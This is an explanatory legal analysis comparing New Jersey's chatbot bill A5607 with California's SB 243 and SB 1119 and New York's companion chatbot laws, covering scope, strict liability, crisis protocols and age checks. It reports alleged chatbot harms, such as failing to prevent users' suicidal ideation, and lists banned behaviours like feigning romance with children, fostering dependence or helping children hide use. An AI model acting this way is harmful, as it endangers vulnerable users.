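# New Jersey's chatbot bill A5607 compared with the companion chatbot laws of California and New York

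## The New Jersey bill and the laws it is compared with

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 would regulate chatbots, which are programs that hold typed or spoken conversations with users. It would treat chatbots as products in injury lawsuits, limit what companies may do with users' conversations, and stop companies from presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice. It would apply to general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. New York and California already regulate companion chatbots, which are built for or capable of a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user.

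In a November 2026 Newsweek article, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, Giella (2026) described A5607 as broader than California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, and New York's AI Companion Models Law. The two earlier laws focus on companion chatbots, while A5607 would also cover customer service, productivity and other general-purpose chatbots. It would apply to businesses that distribute a chatbot or make it available, as well as to its developer. Under the bill, a company could owe damages for a user's injury even if it had taken all reasonable care.

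Those differences are substantial, but Giella compared A5607 only with the older laws. By 17 November, when the article appeared, the governors of both states had signed newer laws on chatbots and children, and the article mentions neither. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, argues that the newer New York law, S9051B, can also apply to general-purpose assistants. If Brinsa is right, New Jersey's advantage in scope is smaller than the Newsweek comparison suggests.

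The comparison therefore involves five measures:

- The New York companion law (the AI Companion Models Law): in force since 5 November 2025.
- SB 243, California: in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.
- California's children's chatbot law: signed in September 2026. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, so unless the act sets its own date it is not yet in effect.
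- A5607, New Jersey: only a bill, before the Assembly since 5 October 2026.
- S9051B, New York: signed on 28 October 2026. It bans listed companion features for users under 18.

New York was the first state to regulate emotionally responsive companions, according to *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a guide for operators by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Operators are the companies that the two laws hold responsible, and they have now worked under those laws for most of a year. Nobody has had to comply with A5607, and legislators may still change its wording.

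### The deaths and lawsuits behind the laws

The deaths of several teenagers motivated much of this legislation. Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after forming an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot. According to LexBlog, his mother, Megan Garcia, was among the advocates who supported State Senator Steve Padilla in drafting SB 243. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores cited the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, when legislators passed a bill on chatbots and minors on 5 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Assembly vote was unanimous, despite what Bores called significant opposition from technology and business groups. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to McQue's NPR report *Google is helping write AI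 chatbot safety laws* (2026).

These accounts give a sequence of events, but whether a chatbot caused a death is a question for the courts. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026), a legal overview from January, describes lawsuits against OpenAI by parents and former users who allege that ChatGPT failed to prevent suicidal ideation. Their claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The overview also lists chatbot bills in seven states, including New Jersey.

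The lawsuits bear on which chatbots a law should cover. Setzer was attached to a companion chatbot, the kind that SB 243 and the New York companion law target. The allegations against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. If they are right, a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss some of the worst cases. Technology companies also care about scope. McQue found them trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

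Legislators have also differed over whom to protect. California's measures began with children. Newsom signed SB 243 to protect children and teens from the potential dangers of chatbots, according to Nguyễn's *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens* (2025). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) announced the companion chatbot rules together with age verification and social media warnings. In July 2026, an Assembly committee took up another bill on companion chatbots and children, SB 1119, which the state Senate had passed 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

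The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group that supports A5607, cites a wider range of harms. It told New Jersey legislators that a third of adults had used chatbots. Its written testimony, which Giella quotes, covers suicide and self-harm as well as financial scams, reputational injuries, violence against others and "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that emerge or deepen in long chatbot conversations. All of these can affect adults. EPIC also called chatbots "almost entirely unregulated", which is too strong for companion chatbots in California and New York, but New Jersey's legislature had only bills and no enacted law.

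### The model bill

A5607 originated in the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model bill that legislators in any state can adopt or adapt. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published the model in January 2026. Its central idea is that chatbots are "products, not people". Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire and to an airbag that fails to deploy in a crash. On this view, the company that made and released the chatbot should answer for the damage, and the chatbot's humanlike conversation is no reason to treat it differently from other goods.

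The federation acknowledges that the model would not outlaw chatbots and that no single bill could solve every harm they cause. More than 70 consumer, digital rights, labour, child safety and sexual violence groups from across the political spectrum have endorsed the model, but a legislator can learn little from these endorsements about how courts would apply the liability rule.

The model is also a poor guide to the exact contents of A5607, because it circulates in more than one form and states can borrow only parts of it. The highlights in Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) begin with safety-by-design requirements for features likely to cause harms such as compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors, while those in EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) begin with product liability. In May 2026, EPIC (2026) testified for an Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, that draws only on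 the liability section. A5607 draws on more of the model. According to EPIC, it combines a liability system with limits on the use of personal data for training, targeted advertising and profiling (processing a person's data to classify personality or behaviour).

### A5607 in the New Jersey Assembly

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. They introduced it on 5 October 2026. The Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it on 19 October, with five votes in favour, one against and one abstention.

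Danielsen, the bill's sponsor, also chairs that committee. Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, reports that Danielsen defended the bill as "explicitly making it a product under the liability framework" and as a way to ensure that companies take care not to cause injury. Antwan McClellan, a Republican, voted against the bill. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted for it but admitted to "certain reservations". Pizarro doesn't give McClellan's reason or specify Murphy's reservations.

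The sharpest criticism came from Paul Kanitra, a Republican, who spoke of cavemen who had not discovered fire and now wanted to stomp it out. He then abstained. LegiScan's *NJ A2710* (2026) also lists Kanitra under a much blunter bill, the Authentic Relationships Act, so he does not appear to oppose all chatbot regulation. That bill would ban companies from creating, selling or distributing AI that simulates romantic or sexual relationships with people, according to BillTrack50's *Authentic Relationships Act*. It would also let people who suffer emotional, financial or relational harm from a violation sue for punitive damages. Kanitra's two positions are compatible if he objected to A5607's breadth, but Pizarro's report does not make clear whether he did.

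Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, told the committee that manipulative chatbots affect people of all ages and that the state could not rely on promises from technology executives. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, also testified in support. After the vote, questions remained about the bill's effectiveness and geographic scope. Because anyone can open a chatbot from anywhere, legislators would do well to settle the question of scope before the bill goes further.

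The committee sent A5607 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee the same day. The bill was still there on 17 November, and there is no report of later action as of early December. Appropriations can advance it, with or without amendments, or take no action. If it advances, it would still need to pass the full Assembly and the Senate and be signed by Governor Mikie Sherrill. Giella mentions no Senate companion, a matching bill that sponsors often introduce so both chambers can work on a proposal at once.

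Several narrower chatbot bills are before the same legislature. A4732, which Sweeney also sponsors, would only require the operator of an AI companion to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4732* (2026) sets a civil penalty, paid to the state, of $15,000 per violation. A5272 and its Senate twin S4474, both from June 2026, would establish safety requirements for companion operators, as LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026) records. A5090 would apply to any publicly accessible generative AI platform, but only where the company fails to prevent specified wrongs. These are conduct that would amount to murder, assault, theft by deception or extortion, or certain offences against children if a human had committed it, and information that helps a user commit such a crime. New Jersey Legislature's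 *GAI Accountability Act* (2026) sets the penalty at $20,000 per violation and gives companies a defence if they used reasonable efforts to prevent the violation. It explicitly covers any platform accessible to New Jersey residents.

### Strict liability, negligence and the right to sue

A5090's defence of reasonable efforts raises the main legal question in this field, which is whether a careful company should still have to pay for harm. Suppose the charger in the Consumer Federation of America's comparison overheats and burns a kitchen. Under negligence law, the owner has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a heat test that a careful manufacturer would have run. If the manufacturer ran every sensible test, the claim fails and the owner bears the loss.

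Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The owner would normally still have to prove that the charger had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the fire. But the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the charger diligently. A5607 would apply this kind of rule to chatbot providers, its term for the companies it holds responsible.

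Andrew Macurdy, the Assembly member who sponsors A5090, made the general argument for liability at a hearing on 19 October, the day A5607 cleared its committee. He said that companies facing a real possibility of civil liability "will take stronger measures" (Seewald, 2026, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*). That argument supports a negligence rule as well as a strict one, since a company that can avoid liability by showing reasonable efforts has good reason to make them. Strict liability goes further by moving the cost of an accident from the injured person to the company even when nobody was careless.

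Industry groups object to this. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that AI systems are not "products" in the sense that strict liability requires and that existing fraud and negligence law already covers bad actors "without punishing responsible developers". Strict liability would change the position of responsible developers most, because careless developers can be held liable under either rule.

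A second dispute is over how companies would respond. Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association warned at Macurdy's hearing that state-specific rules could hurt smaller developers and lead some companies to withhold products from New Jersey. He was discussing Macurdy's bills, mainly the disclosure requirements in A5275, but his concern about differing state rules also applies to A5607. Ross Barnes, founder of the British AI consultancy Galahad, made the opposite prediction to Newsweek. He said that once one state adopted a product rule, others would follow, and companies would design one chatbot to satisfy the toughest law because maintaining a separate version for each state makes little sense. Neither offered figures, and the response may well depend on the size of the company.

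A private right of action lets people sue a company directly for breaking a statute, instead of waiting for a public official, usually the attorney general, to enforce it. California's SB 243 gives users this right, while New York's companion law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as Morrison Foerster notes. A5607 would let both users and the attorney general sue over breaches of certain provisions. These suits would be separate from claims over injuries. For example, a user harmed because a company sold a record of private conversations could sue under A5607, while a user injured by a chatbot could bring a product liability claim.

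## Which chatbots and which companies are covered

A user can bring these claims only if the statute covers both the chatbot and the company behind it. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, while New York's 2025 definition depends on what its maker designed it to do. New York's newer law and A5607 largely drop companionship as a condition of coverage.

### California's definition

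California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot, in *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, as an AI system that people can address in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The section mentions humanlike traits and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions as relevant to meeting those needs.

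The definition in SB 243 depends on what a chatbot is "capable" of, so a chatbot sold as an office assistant fits if it can also console a lonely user over repeated conversations and remember the details. General-purpose chatbots with memory can do this, so SB 243 probably covers them. It is less clear whether the law covers chatbots without memory. The definition lists two features after the word "including", and a company could argue that a chatbot needs both, while a plaintiff could argue that they are only examples.

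Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition adds a condition that a reasonable person could believe the chatbot was human. In the code, that condition is part of the rule on when an operator must disclose that users are talking to a machine. Few adults mistake ChatGPT for a person, so if the condition were part of the definition, ChatGPT could be exempt from the whole law instead of one disclosure duty.

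SB 243 has three exclusions:

- Business tools: bots that serve only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance.
- Video games: characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Voice devices: stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

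The business exclusion depends on the word "only". Shortly before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* described a hotel's virtual concierge that remembers repeat guests, asks about their earlier stays and keeps them talking to try to sell a longer booking. The law firm warned that the bill could make such an assistant a serious legal liability. Because the concierge builds rapport in order to sell, it arguably does more than customer service. The exclusion for voice devices is also narrow. A speaker that runs a current chatbot with memory may well fail both of that exclusion's conditions.

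An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this includes any business that offers a covered chatbot, as well as developers. A developer that only licenses its AI model to other businesses has a good argument that those businesses are the operators.

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, California's chatbot law for children, on 10 September 2026. The act adopts SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot unchanged. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027, and most apply only to operators that let children use the chatbot. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and employers that offer one only to staff.

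Those exemptions suggest that California's legislators thought their definition covered more than virtual friends, since otherwise they would not have needed to exempt campus and workplace assistants. The act's short title, Adam's Law, also suggests a broad reading if it refers to Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

### New York's two definitions

The New York companion law is much narrower. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The system must do this in three ways, and the word "and" joins them, so all three are necessary:

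- It keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and encourage further use.
- It asks questions about the user's emotions that the user did not invite.
- It keeps up a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, a comparison by the data privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes California's definition as slightly broader, because a chatbot can meet it without keeping a history or asking unsolicited questions. The difference seems more than slight for general-purpose chatbots, since many of them keep a history but seldom ask about a user's feelings unprompted.

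The New York companion law also excludes customer service systems, internal business systems, and anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose chatbot sold as a work tool has a strong claim to that last exclusion. But *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a guide from the law firm Manatt, calls the definition broad and says it goes beyond chatbots designed as companions. That could be right for a chatbot that does all three things without being called a companion, but the words "designed to simulate" give the maker of a general-purpose chatbot an obvious defence.

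S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes that defence. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not mention relationships, social needs or emotions. It includes the companions that the 2025 law covers and expressly extends beyond them.

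S9051B also has narrower exclusions. It uses the 2025 law's definition of an AI companion but replaces the exceptions with its own. It exempts a customer service bot or a productivity tool only if the bot serves solely that purpose and "is unable to respond on topics outside" it. An office assistant that will also write a bedtime story can therefore be exempt from the 2025 law but not from S9051B. Systems that a business uses internally remain exempt.

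Brinsa is therefore right that the law can cover general-purpose assistants. Both sides of the debate read the bill this way before it passed. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, described the bill's subject as generative AI chatbots that give a minor ongoing, adaptive responses. Business groups complained about this breadth. A court could still read the act more narrowly because its title includes the word "companion", but the definition gives little support for that reading.

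The ban protects only minors, but it also affects adults, because an operator has to check every user's age before offering them the restricted features.

Both New York laws place their duties on the operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user. The term also covers a provider's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. S9051B also defines a "responsible party" as an operator or any individual who controls the operator's compliance, but never uses the term again, so the definition creates no additional duties.

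### A5607 and the model bill's wording

The official statement on A5607, which Pizarro reproduces, uses "chatbot" and "chatbot provider" without defining them. The scope Giella describes closely matches that of the model bill.

Fairplay's copy of the model defines a chatbot as "any artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". This definition is wider than that of S9051B, which covers only generative AI. A bot that picks its replies from a script would count under the model as long as the exchange resembled a conversation. The model has no exclusions for customer service, video games, voice devices or workplace tools.

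Under the model, a chatbot provider is "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". Read literally, this includes an app store. A user is any natural person of any age.

This wording comes from the model, which New Jersey's legislators did not copy exactly. For example, the model would let companies keep chat logs for ten years, while A5607 generally limits this to two. The sponsors may also have changed the definitions, but Giella's description of the companies that A5607 would cover follows the model almost phrase by phrase.

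California's and New York's laws already apply to a business that offers someone else's chatbot to the public. A5607 would also cover companies further up the supply chain, so that a developer could not avoid responsibility by leaving the public-facing part to a customer. Giella presents the coverage of distributors as an extension beyond developers, but compared with the other two states' laws, the bill's extension is to those upstream companies.

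### Four chatbots compared

Four imaginary products show where the definitions differ. The first is a companion app that remembers its users, asks how they are feeling and talks about their private lives. The second is a general-purpose chatbot with memory that its developer offers directly to the public. The third is a shop's customer service bot, which handles orders and returns. The fourth is a homework helper from a small tutoring business, which uses another company's AI model behind its own chat window. The helper answers questions on any subject but forgets each session when it ends.

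The table shows whether each measure covers the product and, if so, who is responsible under it. SB 1119 shares a column with SB 243 because both define a companion chatbot the same way. The entries for A5607 assume that the bill's definitions follow the model's.

| Product | New York companion law | SB 243 and SB 1119 | S9051B | A5607, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Yes: the app company | Yes: the app company | Yes: the app company | Yes: the app company and any distributor |
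| General-purpose chatbot with memory | Probably not | Probably: the developer | Yes: the developer | Yes: the developer and any distributor |
| Shop's customer service bot | No | No, if it does only customer service | No, if it cannot go off topic; otherwise the shop | Yes: the shop and the bot's developer |
| Homework helper on a licensed model | No | Doubtful; if covered, the tutoring business | Yes: the tutoring business | Yes: the tutoring business and probably the model's developer |

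The second row weakens the usual argument that A5607 is new. From January, New York law will cover general-purpose chatbots where children are concerned, and California's law probably covers them already. A5607 would still be the only one of the five that clearly covers general-purpose chatbots for users of every age.

A5607 differs most clearly from the other measures in how it treats the shop's returns bot. But S9051B could also cover the bot, because the shop loses its exemption if a customer can get the bot to discuss unrelated subjects such as football or heartbreak. Many businesses now build their bots on general AI models, which will discuss such subjects unless someone restricts them.

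The table matters most to the tutoring business, which may think of the chatbot as its supplier's product. Brinsa warns that a brand in this position should not assume that S9051B is only its vendor's problem. Under A5607 the supplier would probably share the responsibility, but it could argue that it had created a model and that the tutoring business had created the chatbot, because the model bill defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot. The sponsors could rule out that argument by naming suppliers of AI models in the definition of a provider.

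### The dispute over breadth

Supporters of broad coverage point to the harm chatbots can do. The model bill's introduction says the bill is meant to cover all chatbots and protect all users, because recent lawsuits describe devastating harm to adults as well as children. Ross Barnes, the AI consultant, made a similar case to Giella for covering ordinary commercial bots. He said a customer who gets bad advice wants to know who is responsible and does not care whether the advice came from a person or a machine.

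Business groups respond that broad definitions cover useful products. The Business Council of New York State opposed the bill that became S9051B in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, calling the bill's definition "far too broad" and contrasting it with the 2025 companion law. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

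Broad coverage matters more when a law also imposes strict liability. Illinois's H.B. 5044 would place a duty to prevent injury on any chatbot provider, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). NetChoice objected to the bill partly on the grounds that the same answer may help one user and harm another, so no company can predict every failure before release. This objection is strongest for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for almost anything. But those are also the chatbots in the lawsuits against OpenAI, and being unpredictable is an odd reason to exempt a product.

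The critics have a better case on the shop's bot. The deaths and delusions that supporters cite involve long, open-ended conversations, which a bot that can only track parcels does not hold. Yet A5607 would require the shop to assess its bot for risks of harm every month, just as OpenAI would have to for ChatGPT. New Jersey could spare such businesses by borrowing New York's condition and exempting bots that cannot leave their topic. This condition is hard to meet because users are good at getting language models to ignore their instructions, but it puts the burden on the business that chose a chatbot capable of more than the job required.

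Bills in other states define the chatbots they cover by purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), a survey of state bills, describes proposals in Alabama and Oklahoma that cover systems intentionally designed or modified to provide counselling or mental health support. Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana cover chatbots that simulate a therapist's conversation and lead the user to reasonably believe they are providing treatment. These bills exclude scripted output and triage tools. Definitions like these would exempt nearly every shop. The Alabama and Oklahoma proposals would miss a general-purpose chatbot that drifts into counselling although nobody designed it for that.

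### Lobbying over the definitions

A company that wants to keep a product out of a chatbot law has good reason to try to influence the law's definitions. The most direct evidence is McQue's report that Google was helping to write state chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes. Google would benefit from a law limited to products sold as companions, because its own chatbot, Gemini, is general-purpose.

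The record in California is less clear. According to a California Legislature floor analysis from September 2025, legislators amended SB 243 to exempt smart speakers and video games and to replace outside audits with self-reporting, and some supporters then withdrew. The exemptions help the makers of those products, but that alone does not show that the makers asked for them.

OpenAI instead joined Common Sense Media in early 2026 in proposing a California ballot measure with comprehensive chatbot rules. A company that helps draft rules can influence their content even if it accepts that they will cover its product. Child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the two partners halted the measure. SB 1119 then built on its framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

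Bloomberg Government reported that business groups resisted New York's bill. They lost on their main point, the bill's scope. The original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, applied to any "advanced chatbot". The final act renames this a "covered AI companion" but keeps the core of the definition word for word. It drops the original's separate category for chatbot developers. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is still an operator, but one that only supplies other businesses benefited from the change.

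### Geographic scope

If A5607 uses the model bill's definition of a user, the committee's doubt about its geographic scope is easy to understand. The model defines a user as any natural person and does not say where that person has to be. Courts generally presume that a state's statutes do not apply outside its borders, so a judge would be unlikely to let someone in Texas sue under A5607 over a chatbot used in Texas. The harder cases involve conversations that cross state lines, such as one that a New Jersey resident starts in Newark and finishes in Manhattan.

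Among the existing laws, SB 243 covers anyone who makes a platform available to a user in California, and Morrison Foerster notes that the operator's location doesn't matter. The New York companion law covers personal use within the state. S9051B is the most precise. It covers conduct if at least some of it happens in New York, but it does not cover a conversation with a user who is somewhere else at the time. If the commuter were under 18, S9051B would cover their conversation in Manhattan but not in Newark.

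A5607 could base coverage on either location or residence. A residence rule would protect New Jersey residents wherever they travel, but providers would need to know where each user lives. Under a location rule, a provider could estimate coverage from the user's internet connection, but the estimate would be unreliable for people who disguise their connections.

Even with clear wording, a New Jersey court would need personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant, to hear a user's suit against a company. Chambers lists challenges to personal jurisdiction among the ways companies have had product liability cases dismissed. Most large chatbot developers have their headquarters in other states, and a small developer abroad may have no presence in New Jersey beyond a website. The legislature cannot remove the constitutional limit on jurisdiction, but it can at least adopt a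 sentence like New York's specifying where the user must be.

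## What California requires of companion chatbot operators

An operator must comply with SB 243 once its companion chatbot has a user in California. The act is only a few pages long and leaves most practical decisions to operators (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). SB 1119, the children's law that Newsom signed in September 2026, is many times longer. It repeals SB 243's duties towards minors and replaces them with detailed rules on age checks, time limits, risk assessments and audits.

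### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

SB 243 requires an operator to give users a clear and conspicuous notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person talking to it "would be misled to believe" that it was human. This requirement probably covers a companion with a human name, a photograph and a realistic voice, but probably not a chatbot that its operator openly presents as AI.

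The test concerns a reasonable person, not the actual user. A user who comes to believe, after weeks of conversation, that the chatbot is human has no right to a notice if most people wouldn't have believed it, even though that user may need one most. SB 243 also doesn't say when the notice must appear or whether the operator has to repeat it.

### The crisis protocol

An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users, whether adults or children, unless the operator maintains a crisis protocol. The protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. It must also include showing users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or a crisis text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

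It is hard to decide when a user has expressed suicidal thoughts. "I want to kill myself" clearly counts, but "I won't be around next week" may come from someone in danger or from someone going on holiday. SB 243 sets no standard for how sure the operator has to be. It also doesn't require the operator to end the conversation, have an employee review it or contact anyone.

The law is just as unspecific about what operators must publish. A page that names a hotline and describes the operator's filters in general terms may be enough. Operators have a fair reason to withhold some detail, since a precise list of trigger phrases would show users how to avoid them.

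### Duties towards known minors

Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 243 as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must do three more things:

- **Disclosure:** tell the user that they are talking to AI, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person.
- **Break reminders:** at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
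- **Sexual content:** take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

These duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and SB 243 does not define "knows". An operator knows a user's age if the user enters a date of birth at sign-up. It is less clear whether an operator knows that a user is a minor if the user mentions a maths test and a curfew to the chatbot but no employee reads the conversation. The knowledge requirement also gives operators some incentive not to ask users their age.

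Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to close this gap with SB 300. According to LegiList's *SB 300* (2026), the duties would have applied once an operator had constructive knowledge that a user was a minor, which generally means the operator should have known.

SB 243's other wording also has gaps. Operators must provide the break reminder "by default", which suggests that someone may switch it off, but the law doesn't specify who, or whether a ten-minute pause restarts the three-hour period. The rule on sexual content may not cover a written sexual role-play that never tells the minor to do anything. SB 300 would have extended that rule to any sexually explicit material.

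The state Senate passed SB 300 by 38–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 300*, 2026), but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026). By then SB 1119 was about to repeal the duties that SB 300 would have strengthened.

### The suitability warning and the annual report

Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This duty is unconditional, and the warning must appear in the app, browser or any other format through which users reach the platform. SB 243 does not require operators to explain which minors are at risk or why, so parents may learn very little from the warning.

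From 1 July 2027, each operator must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. The report must not contain personal information, and the office must post data from it online. A report filed in July 2027 would cover referrals issued in 2026, so operators should already be recording them.

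The figures will be hard to interpret. An operator with more users will probably issue more referrals, but the report will not include the number of users, so nobody can calculate a referral rate. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved or that false alarms have increased. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it names no method, and the report will not include the measurements.

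SB 243's reporting duty starts on 1 July 2027, but the rest of the law is already in force, as National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) points out. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* incorrectly gives the July 2027 date for the whole law. Operators have had to publish their crisis protocols for most of a year, but they have not yet had to publish figures on how those protocols work. Before July 2027, outsiders can check compliance by reading the protocol and testing the chatbot, but SB 243 doesn't give them access to the operator's records.

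### The 2025 veto

SB 243 was the milder of two chatbot bills that reached Newsom in autumn 2025. The other, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, would have barred companies from making a companion chatbot available to children if it was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). The Senate had already narrowed the bill in response to opposition. ArcaMax reported that Adam Raine's parents were among the advocates who urged Newsom to support it.

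Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, he supported the bill's aim but objected that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

That was a reasonable reading of the bill. A developer can make harmful answers rare, but it is much harder to show that a general-purpose chatbot is incapable of giving one. An operator that could not show this would have had to bar children from using its chatbot. The bill's supporters could reply that children should not have access to such a chatbot.

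Newsom also promised to build on SB 243 with a new bill in 2026 that would let young people use AI safely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### From veto to Adam's Law

That new bill, SB 1119, started alongside a parallel bill, AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August 2026 at Padilla's request. The Senate gave SB 1119 final approval the next day, and Newsom signed it into law as Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026. SB 1119 amends section 22602, which contains most of SB 243's duties, and adds a new chapter to the code, starting at section 21810.

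The act, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, but the company supported the bill, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

SB 1119 differs from AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed, mainly in letting children keep access to chatbots. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them. SB 1119 allows such a chatbot if the operator takes reasonable measures against harm and follows a long list of rules.

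Legislators also softened SB 1119 by leaving two earlier requirements out of the final act. According to the successive summaries that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, earlier drafts would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits.

### Age checks

SB 1119 requires an operator to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. The protections therefore largely don't depend on whether the operator already knows that a user is a child.

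For apps, the age check relies on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. The app's developer then receives a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.

Websites often have no such signal, in which case the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general proposed detailed regulations in May 2026. The proposal would accept methods such as facial age estimation and government identification but reject a user's own statement of age, such as ticking a box marked "I am over 18".

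An operator that keeps children out has only one other main duty, to publish a description of how it checks ages. Some companies may decide that excluding children is cheaper than complying with the rest of the act. Children would then lose access to those companies' chatbots, the result Newsom wanted to avoid in 2025, although this time each operator would choose for itself.

### Rules for chatbots that children use

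Operators that admit children must set the following defaults on a child's account:

- The chatbot does not carry information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use across the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay as they are if no parent has linked an account. The act's memory rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. These users can, for instance, return to a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

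The time limits make SB 243's three-hour reminder almost redundant, because a child on the default settings cannot chat for three hours in a day. SB 1119 does require operators to remind children "periodically" that they are talking to AI, but sets no interval.

The act then lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, several of them typical of companion products. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support and discouraging the child from taking breaks. The list also covers helping a child hide their use from a parent and using praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Operators will have to judge what praise is disproportionate, and courts may have to review their judgments.

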